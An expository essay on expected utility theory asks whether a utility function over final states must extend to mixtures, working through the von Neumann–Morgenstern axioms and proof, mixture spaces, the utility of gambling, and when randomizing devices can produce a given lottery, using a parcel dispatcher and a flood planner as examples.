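# Mixed outcomes and expected utility: must a utility function over final states extend to mixtures?

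## Outputs, final states and the question about mixtures

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the result is uncertain. It assigns a number, the utility, to each possible result, and values an option by the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each result.

That rule requires assigning a utility to each final state and averaging those utilities whenever the final state is uncertain. A person can accept the utilities and still ask why anyone must average them. A more basic question is whether the mixture is available as an option at all and, if it isn't, why anyone should need a value for it.

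### Final states, outputs and mixtures

A final state is a complete description of how things turn out, in every respect the chooser cares about. Decision theorists more often call it an "outcome" or "consequence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors count every fact about the chooser's situation that they care about as part of the consequence. So a $100 prize is not strictly a final state, but a total fortune that includes the $100 might be.

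An output is something a system, such as a person, a firm or a program, can actually do. The usual word in the literature is "act". People want final states for their own sake and outputs for what they lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, describes outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preferences and acts as the objects of instrumental ones.

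A mixture, or lottery, is a list of final states with probabilities that sum to one. A single final state with probability one also counts as a mixture. The formalism works whether the probabilities are objective chances, as with a fair coin, or somebody's degrees of belief.

Suppose a dispatcher has one parcel to send and cares about nothing except when it arrives. That leaves three final states. In X0, the worst, the parcel never arrives. In X1 it arrives a day late, and in X2, the best, it arrives on time. On a good day she has four outputs:

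| Output | What the dispatcher does | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Y0 | leaves the parcel in the depot | X0 for certain |
| Y1 | sends it by the valley road | X1 for certain |
| Y2 | sends it by express van | X2 for certain |
| Y3 | sends it over the mountain pass | X0 or X2, with probability one half each |

Y3 is a single output that leads to a mixture. The dispatcher does one definite thing, and the uncertainty comes afterwards.

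Tossing a coin between Y0 and Y2 looks much the same from a distance: on heads the parcel stays in the depot, on tails it goes by express van, and it again has an even chance of ending in X0 or X2. But this is randomizing over outputs, that is, picking between outputs by a chance device, and it differs from Y3 in what it requires. It requires the express van, which Y3 doesn't. It also requires a dispatcher who will do what the coin tells her. If the coin comes down heads, the van is still standing in the yard, and she has no reason to leave the parcel where it is. With the pass, the parcel is already on the mountain by the time she learns anything. (She could perhaps bind herself in advance to obey the coin, and then "toss and obey" would be a fifth output with an uncertain result. That enlarges the list of things she can do. It doesn't follow from the list she started with.)

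### Two functions

The utility function over final states, u, assigns a number to each of X0, X1 and X2, with higher numbers for better states. V is the value of an output, or of the mixture it leads to. Many treatments use the word "utility" for both, which is harmless unless we are asking how one constrains the other.

If every output has a certain result, there is nothing to ask. V(Y1) is just u(X1), and likewise for Y0 and Y2. Y3 is where the two functions come apart, because u has no entry for "X0 or X2, even odds". It has an entry for X0 and an entry for X2. Something has to take the dispatcher from those two numbers to a value for Y3, and the usual candidate is the weighted-sum rule:

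V(Y3) = ½ · u(X0) + ½ · u(X2)

If an output leads to X0, X1 and X2 with probabilities p0, p1 and p2, the rule sets its value at p0 · u(X0) + p1 · u(X1) + p2 · u(X2), which is called the output's expected utility.

The entry on rival theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise divides expected utility theory into a utility function on consequences, a probability function, and an "aggregation norm", which equates the value of an act with its expected utility. Some rival theories keep the utilities and the probabilities and replace only the norm.

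### A short exchange from 2012

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, posted an essay about measuring a system's optimization power (roughly, how small a target the system hits among all the possibilities). He found that the measure behaved badly when the system's results were uncertain. One commenter thought that much of the trouble came from starting with final states, and proposed starting with the possible outputs and assigning a utility to each. This would avoid mixed states, the commenter argued, because a system can't half-produce one output and half-produce another. The commenter allowed that a system might follow a strategy that produces output Y1 half of the time, but said that this requires a different utility calculation.

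Another reader asked the natural follow-up. What utility does an output get if it leads to a mixture of final states? A weighted sum?

The commenter answered, "Presumably." The commenter thought a weighted sum does capture risk aversion, because risk aversion follows from a nonlinear utility function, but called this debatable. The commenter added that if one output leads to X1 and another leads to X2, there need not be an output that leads to half X1 and half X2.

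The original proposal didn't need that "Presumably". If we assign utilities directly to outputs, Y3 has a utility just as Y1 does, and we don't have to compute it from anything else. The weighted sum comes in only if we want to derive V from u. Doing so would save work for a dispatcher with three final states and forty routes, who could evaluate three things instead of forty, but that doesn't show that the weighted sum gives the right answers.

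The two added remarks also address different questions. The remark that a half-and-half output may be missing concerns what the system can do, and has no bearing on how to value the mixtures it can bring about. The remark on risk aversion defends the weighted sum against one objection, and the strength of that defence does not depend on whether every mixture is available.

### Existence, domain and form

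So there are three questions here.

The question of existence is whether any output leads to a given mixture. For the dispatcher and the even chance of X0 or X2, the answer depends on whether the pass is open, not on her preferences.

The domain of her ranking might have to include the mixture even when the pass is closed. The standard theorem behind the weighted sum, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, assumes preferences over a set of lotteries that is closed under mixing, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The three final states X0, X1 and X2 then have infinitely many mixtures, one for every way of dividing the probability among them, and her ranking must include them all for the theorem to apply. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which also derives probabilities from preferences, requires preferences over every possible assignment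 of outcomes to circumstances, including some that nobody could choose even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an "act" that results in a miserable wet stroll if it rains and also if it doesn't.

Form: if the ranking does cover the mixture, must V be the weighted sum?

The answers to the questions of existence, domain and form can combine in most of the ways one would expect. If the pass is closed and the dispatcher has no opinion about even chances of losing the parcel, the mixture doesn't exist as an output and her ranking doesn't cover it, so the question of form doesn't arise. But she might instead write standing orders for the whole year, before anyone knows which roads will be open, and rank every mixture by its expected utility. If the pass then stays shut all year, the mixture never exists as an output, even though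 her ranking covers it and has the expected utility form.

Or let the pass be open, and let the dispatcher judge each output by the worst final state it might lead to. She ranks every mixture there is. She puts Y3 level with Y0, since either might end in X0, and she does so however good X2 is and however small the risk. Her ranking covers everything, and it doesn't follow the weighted-sum rule. (It may be a bad ranking, but that needs an argument, and the bare fact that u exists doesn't supply one.)

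The hardest combination to make sense of is a mixture that exists but is missing from the ranking. The pass and the valley road are both open, and the dispatcher has no settled view on which is better. She will still send the parcel somehow. Some economists hold that preference is just choice, or the disposition to choose, so whatever she does completes her ranking. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgment that explains choice. She may lack such a judgment, and many of them think rationality doesn't require her to have one.

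### When a ranking is enough

If the pass is closed again, every output has a certain result, and the dispatcher needs to know only that X2 is better than X1 and X1 better than X0. She sends the express van if it is running and uses the valley road if it isn't.

An ordinal utility function assigns numbers to options to represent only how they rank. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). Different sets of numbers can represent the same ranking. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe that person correctly, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, ordinalists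 such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices like these are the only evidence about utility, and that economists should therefore stop treating it as a numerical quantity.

Now suppose the pass is open and the express van is out of service. The dispatcher must choose between Y1, which gives X1 for sure, and Y3, which gives an even chance of X0 or X2, and she uses the weighted-sum rule. If her utilities for X0, X1 and X2 are 0, 9 and 10, then V(Y1) is 9 and V(Y3) is 5, so she sends the parcel by the valley. If they are 0, 1 and 10, then V(Y1) is 1 and V(Y3) is still 5, so she sends it over the mountain. Both sets of numbers rank the final states identically. If the ranking is all that is real about her utilities, then the rule yields opposite choices in the same situation.

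The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility illustrates this point with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Taking it guarantees the middle outcome, being dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home gives a 60% chance of the worst outcome, getting wet, and a 40% chance of the best, being dry and unencumbered. If the utilities from worst to best are 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 2, 4 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, but the first favors taking the umbrella and the second favors leaving it.

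What did change is how far up the middle outcome sits between the worst and the best. For the parcel, the quantity that matters is

t = (u(X1) − u(X0)) / (u(X2) − u(X0))

The weighted-sum rule ranks X1 for sure above a gamble between X0 and X2 whenever t is larger than the gamble's chance of X2. In the umbrella case, t falls from one half to one third while the chance of the best outcome is 40%, so the ranking switches from favoring X1 to favoring the gamble.

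A utility function that gives t a meaning is cardinal. Its numbers are fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen, so ratios of differences are the same on every admissible scale, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, changes neither t nor the option the rule recommends. Squaring them can change the recommendation. With utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1, the rule recommends the valley road over the pass, but with their squares, 0, 0.36 and 1, it recommends the pass.

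If moving probability from a worse final state to a better one is an improvement, the ranking settles every comparison among these options except X1 for sure against the even chance of X0 or X2. Y3 is better than Y0 and worse than Y2, whatever the numbers. The commenter's example, half X1 and half X2, falls between X1 and X2, and it is better than Y3 because it has X1 wherever Y3 has X0.

Some rules need only a ranking. The dispatcher who looks only at the worst case can choose using ordinal utilities alone, and so can one who looks only at the best case, though they reach opposite answers. V can also stay ordinal, since a dispatcher who has ranked Y0, Y1, Y2 and Y3 directly can choose from that list without knowing t. She needs cardinal utilities when she wants to use u to work out where Y3 ranks, by a rule that weighs how much better X2 is than X1 against how much worse X0 is.

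The usual way to find the value of t is to vary the odds, a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and von Neumann later rediscovered. We set u(X0) to 0 and u(X2) to 1, and look for the gamble between X0 and X2 that the dispatcher finds exactly as good as X1 for sure. If that gamble has a three-quarters chance of X2, then u(X1) is ¾. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answer puts X1 at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up.

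But the step from "exactly as good" to "¾" already uses the weighted-sum rule. The dispatcher must also compare X1 with gambles at whatever odds the method requires, though she has only ever been offered an even gamble. Cardinal utility can be constructed without lotteries (Franz Alt published one such construction in 1936), but this leaves open whether the resulting numbers are the right ones to average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoid assuming the rule by starting from preferences among mixtures and deriving u and the weighted sum together.

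## How the weighted sum follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a ranking of mixtures meets four conditions, there is a function u on the final states whose weighted sum orders every mixture as the ranking does. We can then define u(X1) using the gamble that the dispatcher finds exactly as good as X1, and we have to prove that u obeys the weighted-sum rule.

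### The triangle and the axioms

A mixture of X0, X1 and X2 is a set of three probabilities, so we can draw all the mixtures as points of a triangle. Each corner is one of the final states with certainty. The mountain pass, Y3, is halfway along the side that joins X0 to X2. If P and Q are any two points, a·P + (1 − a)·Q is the mixture that yields P with probability a and Q otherwise. It lies on the straight line between P and Q, so mixing two points of the triangle always gives another point of the triangle. The theorem requires a ranking of all these points, and the dispatcher's outputs are only four of them.

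In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a person who can say which of any two imagined events she prefers, and they call it "a very natural extension" to let her also compare combinations of events with stated probabilities. They argue that anybody who can imagine two situations can also imagine facing one or the other at given odds. They found it easier to doubt that a person always has a preference. Their argument understates the assumption a little, because the proof uses the dispatcher's preference between X1 and a 70% chance of X2, not just her ability to imagine that gamble. She therefore needs preferences about every mixture in the domain.

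In the axioms, P ≽ Q means that P is at least as good as Q, P ≻ Q means that P is better than Q, and P ~ Q means that they are equally good.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P | The ranking compares any two mixtures |
| Transitivity | If P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R | The ranking has no circles |
| Continuity | If P ≻ Q ≻ R, then Q ~ a·P + (1 − a)·R for some a strictly between 0 and 1 | Whatever lies between a better and a worse option is exactly as good as some gamble between them |
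| Independence | P ≽ Q if and only if a·P + (1 − a)·R ≽ a·Q + (1 − a)·R, for every R and every a above 0 | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged |

Continuity rules out a final state so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept. If the parcel held the only dose of a medicine, the dispatcher might rank X1 above every gamble with any chance of X0, even though she prefers X2 to X1. Then no gamble between X0 and X2 matches X1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use a slightly different form of the axiom, in which a small enough chance of a third option, however good or bad, never overturns a strict preference. Given the other axioms, the two forms are equivalent.

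The derivation relies mostly on independence, which also draws most of the criticism. *Theory of Games* doesn't list it in this form. Its axioms concern "abstract utilities" rather than options, so two equally good options count as the same object, and mixing that object with a third in given proportions can give only one result. The notation therefore builds in the assumption that equally good options can be swapped inside a mixture.

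The dispatcher who judges every output by its worst possible result violates both independence and continuity. She violates independence because she prefers X2 to X0 but is indifferent between the mixtures when each is combined half-and-half with X0. She violates continuity because no gamble between X0 and X2 is exactly as good to her as X1, since she ranks any gamble with a chance of X0 as equal to X0.

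### The proof for finitely many final states

Von Neumann and Morgenstern prove the theorem for the general case and call the construction "somewhat lengthy". A short proof works when there are finitely many final states, and three states are enough to illustrate it.

Completeness and transitivity let us rank the final states from the worst, X0, to the best, X2. If X2 is better than X0, we set u(X2) = 1 and u(X0) = 0. Otherwise all the states are equally good, and any constant u works. So far, preferences need to be defined only over the final states, which are the corners of the triangle.

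Let M(p) be the gamble that leads to X2 with probability p and to X0 otherwise. We need to know that a higher p is always better. Take M(0.8) and M(0.6). Both give X2 with probability at least 0.6 and X0 with probability at least 0.2. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, where M(0.8) has X2 and M(0.6) has X0. The part they share, scaled up to a mixture in its own right, is M(0.75), so

M(0.8) = 0.2·X2 + 0.8·M(0.75)

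M(0.6) = 0.2·X0 + 0.8·M(0.75)

Since X2 ≻ X0, independence gives M(0.8) ≻ M(0.6). The same split works for any two probabilities, but applying it to every pair requires the domain to contain the whole side of the triangle from X0 to X2.

By continuity, there is a probability m at which X1 ~ M(m), and it is unique because a higher chance of X2 is always better. Suppose the dispatcher's m is 0.7. We then define u(X1) as 0.7. This requires M(0.7) to be in the domain and the dispatcher to judge it exactly as good as a parcel one day late, although the only gamble between X0 and X2 available to her on any road is M(0.5).

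Suppose next that somebody proposes a river route, P, which loses the parcel with probability 0.2, delivers it a day late with probability 0.5 and delivers it on time with probability 0.3. To value P we separate X1 from the rest. If X1 doesn't happen, the parcel is lost or on time in the ratio 2 to 3, which is M(0.6). So P = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·M(0.6). Since X1 and M(0.7) are equally good, independence lets us substitute one for the other:

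P ~ 0.5·M(0.7) + 0.5·M(0.6)

The domain must now contain P itself, M(0.6), and the mixture on the right.

That mixture is a gamble whose prizes are gambles, and we can reduce it by multiplying the probabilities through. X2 has probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, and X0 has probability 0.35. So P ~ M(0.65), where M(0.65) must also be in the domain, and we set V(P) = 0.65.

The weighted sum gives the same number: 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. This is no accident of the example. After the substitution, each final state contributes its own probability times its matching probability to the total chance of X2, and the matching probabilities are the utilities. For any mixture of the three states, then,

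V(P) = p0·u(X0) + p1·u(X1) + p2·u(X2)

Every mixture is exactly as good as its M(V), and M(V) gets better as V rises, so ranking the mixtures by V gives the dispatcher's order of preference. She prefers the river to the pass, which has a V of 0.5, and the valley road to the river.

With more final states, we repeat the substitution once for each state between the best and the worst. A mixture over a hundred final states takes 98 substitutions, and each produces a partly converted mixture that the ranking has to include. A system doesn't need to be able to bring about any of these mixtures. But if the ranking omits one, the chain of "exactly as good as" comparisons breaks there, though we may still be able to reach some of the conclusion another way.

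If a mixture is just a list of final states with probabilities, the reduction step is arithmetic. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalized the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and proved the reduction as a lemma about probability distributions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had to assume it because their objects were not lists of probabilities. Defining mixtures as lists builds the same assumption into the choice of domain. Two gambles with the same final probabilities become a single point of the triangle, so the dispatcher can no longer prefer finding out in one stage to finding out in two.

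Conversely, any ranking of all mixtures by a weighted sum V satisfies the four axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive because V's values are real numbers. Continuity holds because, if V(P) > V(Q) > V(R), a mixture of P and R in which P has proportion (V(Q) − V(R)) / (V(P) − V(R)) has the same value as Q. Independence holds because, for a > 0, a·V(P) + (1 − a)·V(R) is at least a·V(Q) + (1 − a)·V(R) exactly when V(P) is at least V(Q). Since the four axioms together imply a weighted sum, anyone whose ranking of the full triangle doesn't fit one must break at least one of the axioms.

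### What the numbers mean

Suppose somebody describes the same dispatcher with a different utility function, w, whose weighted sum also puts every mixture in her order. Write w(X0) = d and w(X2) = d + c, where c is positive. She finds X1 exactly as good as M(0.7), so

w(X1) = 0.3·d + 0.7·(d + c) = d + 0.7·c

The same calculation works for any other final state, so w is always d + c·u. Every w of this form works, because the probabilities sum to one and the weighted sum of w is therefore d + c·V. If we want X0 at 20 and X2 at 60, then X1 must be at 48.

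This uniqueness applies only to u as used in a weighted sum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the square of V ranks all the mixtures exactly as V does, but it isn't the weighted sum of its own values at the corners, because it gives M(0.5) a quarter instead of a half. So the axioms force the ranking to be one that a weighted sum can represent, but they don't strictly force the value of a mixture to be a weighted sum. Calling V "the value" instead of V squared is a convention, though a very convenient one.

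Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare the measurement of utility with the history of temperature. When people could say only that one body was warmer than another, any numbers in the right order would have served as temperatures. Thermometers left only the zero and the unit to choose. Probability narrows the choice of utility numbers in the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern ask a person only which of two things she prefers, never how much more she likes one than the other.

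Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical probabilities to measure utility. They insisted on interpreting probability as long-run frequency, because a merely subjective estimate wouldn't give them a numerical basis for the measurement. They also thought one could axiomatize probability and preference together, as Savage later did, but left that for later work.

The calibration gives the dispatcher ratios of differences in utility. On either of the scales above, the step from X0 to X1 is 7/3 as large as the step from X1 to X2 (0.7 to 0.3, or 28 to 12).

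The theorem doesn't show that she cares more than twice as much about the parcel arriving at all as about its arriving on time. According to the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, this utility is cardinal only in relation to the probabilities in the lotteries. She might feel that X1 lies halfway between X0 and X2 and still match it with M(0.7), because she is wary of taking risks with parcels. For this reason, many decision theorists use one function for choices under risk and a separate "value function" for judgments of strength of preference without risk. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) describes that distinction as widely, though not universally, accepted.

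The numbers also can't be used to compare one person with another. Suppose a second dispatcher works at the next depot, and the owner wants to choose a shared route by adding up their utilities. The first dispatcher's choices are the same whether her scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000, but on the longer scale her preference determines the shared route almost every time. The owner needs a way to convert between the two scales, and the dispatchers' preferences among mixtures don't provide one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern make this point twice.

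### Mixture spaces

Nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms mentions final states. The axioms concern objects of some kind, an order among them, and an operation that combines two of them in given proportions. In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor worked out how little that operation has to satisfy. A mixture space is any non-empty set in which every two members x and y, and every number a from 0 to 1, determine a member a·x + (1 − a)·y, on three conditions:

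- 1·x + 0·y = x, so putting all the weight on x gives x.
- a·x + (1 − a)·y = (1 − a)·y + a·x, so the order of naming is irrelevant.
- a·[b·x + (1 − b)·y] + (1 − a)·y = ab·x + (1 − ab)·y, so mixing in two stages comes to the same as mixing once.

Mixtures over final states meet all three, as Parsert and Kaliszyk verify line by line.

Herstein and Milnor also got by with less from the ranking. As Qin and Shubik (2015) set out the axioms, the ranking has to be complete and transitive, and independence has to hold only for equally good options in even proportions: if x ~ z, then ½·x + ½·y ~ ½·z + ½·y. Continuity takes the form that the proportions a at which a·x + (1 − a)·y is at least as good as z form a closed set, and likewise those at which it is at most as good. (A closed set contains its own limits, so a preference that holds at proportions ever closer to one half holds at one half too.)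 From these they derive a function V, unique up to zero and unit, with

V(a·x + (1 − a)·y) = a·V(x) + (1 − a)·V(y)

In the course notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) explains why they stated continuity this way. They wanted to prove the theorem using only closeness between proportions, without a topology on the set of lotteries, which would require deciding which lotteries count as close to one another.

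This is the closest the mathematics comes to the 2012 commenter's idea of assigning utilities directly to outputs. If the outputs themselves formed a mixture space, and the ranking of them met these axioms, V would have the averaging property without anyone listing the final states. But a mixture space contains every mixture of its members, so a set of just four roads out of a depot isn't one.

The axioms can be applied to any mixture space, but the plausibility of the independence axiom depends on what "mixing" means. Bundles of divisible goods form a mixture space, in which an even mixture combines half of one bundle with half of the other. Let x be two litres of glue resin and z two litres of hardener. Each is useless alone, so x ~ z. Mixing x evenly with z gives a litre of resin and a litre of hardener, which make glue, while mixing z evenly with itself gives two litres of hardener. The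 independence axiom requires these mixtures to be equally good, but the first is obviously better.

Resin and hardener can't complement each other when they are mixed as chances instead of quantities, because an even chance of one or the other never delivers both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern rely on this when they stress that the alternatives in a mixture are mutually exclusive. Critics of the independence axiom answer that two exclusive possibilities can still affect each other's value in ways that have nothing to do with getting both.

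### Infinitely many final states

Each mixing step combines two things, so a mixture built from final states in finitely many steps contains only finitely many of them, and the proof works through them one by one. Now suppose the parcel could be any whole number of days late, from one upward, and the dispatcher no longer cares how many. These final states are all equally good, so we can set u to 0 for each. Let Q be the mixture in which the parcel is n days late with probability 1/2ⁿ.

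We can add Q to the finite mixtures, along with everything we get by mixing Q with them. Every member of this enlarged domain has the form a·Q + (1 − a)·F, where F is a finite mixture. We define V as a, the share of Q. Whenever we mix two members, the share of Q in the result is the weighted average of their shares, so a ranking by V satisfies all four axioms. Yet V(Q) is 1, while the weighted sum of u over the states in Q is 0. The axioms therefore permit an odd set of preferences, in which the dispatcher doesn't care how late the parcel is but strictly prefers the uncertain delay Q to any particular delay.

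To exclude her we need a further condition, for example that a mixture is never better than the best final state it might lead to and never worse than the worst. (For finite mixtures, independence already implies this.) Suppose there is a best final state, with utility 1, and a worst, with utility 0. An infinite mixture can be split into its first n states and a remaining tail with probability e. Its value is then (1 − e) times the value of the first part, plus e times the value of the tail. The new condition keeps the value of the tail between 0 and 1, so the tail contributes at most e. As n grows, e approaches 0, so the value of the whole mixture must be the weighted sum of its states' utilities.

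No extra condition can make the weighted sum hold for all infinite mixtures unless u is bounded. If u has no upper limit, we can pick final states with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give them probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Every term of the weighted sum is then at least 1, so the sum exceeds any number we could assign as V. This is the St. Petersburg gamble with utilities in place of money.

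### The utility of gambling

After deriving their result, von Neumann and Morgenstern ask, "Have we not shown too much?" Economists had long questioned whether averages were the right way to value a gamble. A person might enjoy or detest taking chances, apart from what she stands to win or lose, and an average of utilities seems to leave that out.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Since the axioms ensure that such a utility exists, a separate utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level". They thought the axiom on two-stage gambles came closest to excluding a utility of gambling, since somebody who likes gambling might prefer two draws to one. They kept that axiom as plausible, at least until economists had a much more refined psychology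 to work with.

Adding the missing term leads to a contradiction. Suppose the dispatcher values sure results at 0, 0.7 and 1, and adds 0.05 to the weighted sum of anything uncertain because she enjoys suspense. X1 is then exactly as good as M(0.65), since 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.7. But if each is mixed half-and-half with X2, the mixture with X1 is worth 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.9, and the mixture with M(0.65) is worth 0.825 + 0.05 = 0.875. They differ because mixing adds the 0.05 for suspense to X1, while the value of M(0.65) already included it. This violates independence, so the substitution on which the whole proof depends is no longer valid.

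Worse, M(0.99) is 1.04, so she prefers a 1% risk of losing the parcel to being certain that it will arrive on time. If she instead dislikes suspense to the same degree, M(0.01) is −0.04, and she would rather be certain of losing the parcel than have a 1% chance of its arriving.

Diecidue and colleagues prove something close to this in general. In their model, people value risky gambles by expected utility and sure results by a separate function, so their ranking departs from expected utility only when one of the options is certain. They show that even this departure almost unavoidably violates stochastic dominance, the principle that moving probability from worse results to better ones is an improvement. The alternative is to give up transitivity. They speculate that von Neumann and Morgenstern meant this kind of violation when they wrote of a contradiction, and they think it explains why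 economists have mentioned the utility of gambling for over a century but hardly ever modelled it.

A person who satisfies the axioms can still seek out risk. Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, tried to measure a taste for gambling. According to a note printed with their article, a "utility of gambling" in their sense is consistent with maximizing the expected value of some utility function, but Russian roulette is not. Someone who prefers a high probability of a bad result to a low one is like a dispatcher who prefers M(0.5) to M(0.7), and no u can represent such preferences. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, complains that people often misinterpret these utility functions because they forget that the theory disregards the pleasure or displeasure of the act of gambling.

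A dispatcher who does care about suspense has one way to keep the axioms. A final state is supposed to include everything she cares about, so she can treat "on time after an anxious night" as a different final state from "on time", with its own utility. But this adds a corner to the triangle, and she must then rank the mixture that gives the new state probability one, in which she spends the night worrying about a parcel she knows will arrive on time.

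## Why a system may have no output that leads to a given mixture

The dispatcher has to rank every point of the triangle, but her roads and vans let her produce only a few of these mixtures. We can describe a system by a set of outputs and a function f that maps each output to the mixture it leads to. The system can reach only the mixtures that are values of f.

Suppose a wall switch has two settings, where f(up) is "lamp on" for certain and f(down) is "lamp off" for certain. An even chance of the two is also a mixture of those final states, but no setting leads to it. Adding a few more settings wouldn't make the set of mixtures they lead to closed under mixing. There are infinitely many mixtures between any two different ones, one for every proportion, so a system with finitely many outputs reaches a closed set only if all its outputs lead to the same mixture.

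Infinitely many outputs may not be enough either. In *Context and Decision*, the economist Patrick O'Callaghan gives an example in which the alternatives are numbered by the rationals. A mixture of alternatives 0 and 1 can require alternative 1/√2, which isn't rational. Even a continuous range of outputs can leave out a mixture. Suppose the dispatcher can tell a driver how hard to push, on a scale s from 0 to 1. The parcel arrives a day late with probability 1 − s, never arrives with probability s², and arrives on time with probability s − s². At s = 0 it is certain to be late, and at s = 1 it never arrives. An even mixture of those two results has a ½ chance of lateness and no chance of on-time arrival. Only s = ½ gives that chance of lateness, but it also gives a ¼ chance of on-time arrival. As s rises, the driver's results follow a curve through the triangle instead of the straight line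 of mixtures between the two ends.

The set of outcomes a system can reach is sometimes closed under mixing, as with a dial that can set the lamp's chance of lighting to any number from 0 to 1. We have to examine the system to find out whether its set is closed, so the commenter of 2012 was right that a half-and-half output may be missing.

### When a coin fills the gap

Suppose the dispatcher has a coin that lands heads with probability q, and she uses output Y on heads and output Z on tails. Her chance of ending in a final state X is

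q · Pr(X, given Y and heads) + (1 − q) · Pr(X, given Z and tails)

She wants the mixture q·f(Y) + (1 − q)·f(Z), where f does not depend on the coin. The mixture she gets by using a coin matches this one if we can drop "and heads" and "and tails". So she needs a chance device and must do what it indicates, the device must be independent of everything else that affects the result, and X must be the same final state whether or not a coin led to it.

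If all this holds, and the device can produce any probability, she can reach every mixture of the mixtures she had before, but these may not fill the whole triangle. When the express van is out of service, she has only the depot, the valley road and the pass. Only parcels sent over the pass ever arrive on time, and they are lost just as often, so no use of the device can make X2 more likely than X0. She therefore can't match the river route from the proof, which has a 0.3 chance of arriving on time and a 0.2 chance of never arriving.

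Each condition can fail. The wall switch has no way to randomize. A dispatcher with a fair coin does, but a fixed number of tosses yields only probabilities in halves, quarters, eighths and so on, never exactly one third. She can get one third by tossing twice and starting again whenever both tosses land heads, but then there is no limit on how many tosses she might need, so she might not finish before the van leaves at nine.

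The device may also fail to be independent of the facts that determine what each output leads to. Suppose one output pays a prize if it rains, another pays the same prize if the sun shines, and each kind of weather has probability one half. Both outputs lead to an even chance of the prize, so any mixture of the two is also an even chance of the prize. Now suppose the device is a coin that lands heads on 80% of rainy days and 20% of sunny ones. It still lands heads half the time. But if she takes the rain output on heads and the sun output on tails, she wins on 80% of both rainy and sunny days. If she swaps the two, she wins on 20%. Neither result is a mixture of what the two outputs offered. Because the coin is correlated with the weather, using it to choose is a new output with a mixture of its own.

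Suppose the dispatcher has one seat left in the van and two passengers with equal claims to it. She may regard "Ann travels because the dispatcher picked her" as worse than "Ann travels because she won the toss". If so, the toss leads to final states different from the two she could have produced by picking, so it doesn't give her an even mixture of those two.

People do seem to care about such things. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher let each subject keep €7.50 and leave another person with nothing, split the money so that each got €5, or flip a coin between the two. About a third chose to randomize, compared with 6% when both options (money and a mug) were for the subject alone. Shao (2025) argues in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* that a coin can also reduce the regret a person might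 feel afterwards, contrary to the usual view that using one is irrational or at best one of many equally good ways to choose. For a person who feels this way, "lost the parcel, and it was my decision" and "lost the parcel on a coin toss" are different final states, so the toss again leads to final states that choosing directly does not.

### The flood planner

O'Callaghan's main example is a planner who must decide in advance how to respond to the threat of a flood. The two states of nature are flood and no flood, and the planner can either do nothing or evacuate. Her plan assigns an action to each probability of flooding, because when the time comes she will know that probability but not whether a flood is coming. She then carries out the assigned action without question.

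Two actions and two states of nature make four final states. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem asks for a ranking of all the lotteries over them, including this one:

| | No flood | Flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | ½ | ¼ | ¾ |
| Evacuate | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| Total | ¾ | ¼ | 1 |

The planner evacuates with probability ¼, and the flood comes with probability ¼. If her action is independent of the river, she must therefore evacuate in a flood with probability 1/16. But the other three entries already add up to one and leave nothing for that. No independent choice of action, random or otherwise, produces this lottery. (O'Callaghan allows for an exception if there are "mischievous deities".)

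We can test any lottery over the four final states in the same way. If action and river are independent, then

Pr(nothing, no flood) · Pr(evacuate, flood) = Pr(nothing, flood) · Pr(evacuate, no flood)

Here the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/16. The planner could still produce the lottery if she had a perfect flood forecast, but she would have to ignore every warning and evacuate in a third of the cases where no flood was coming.

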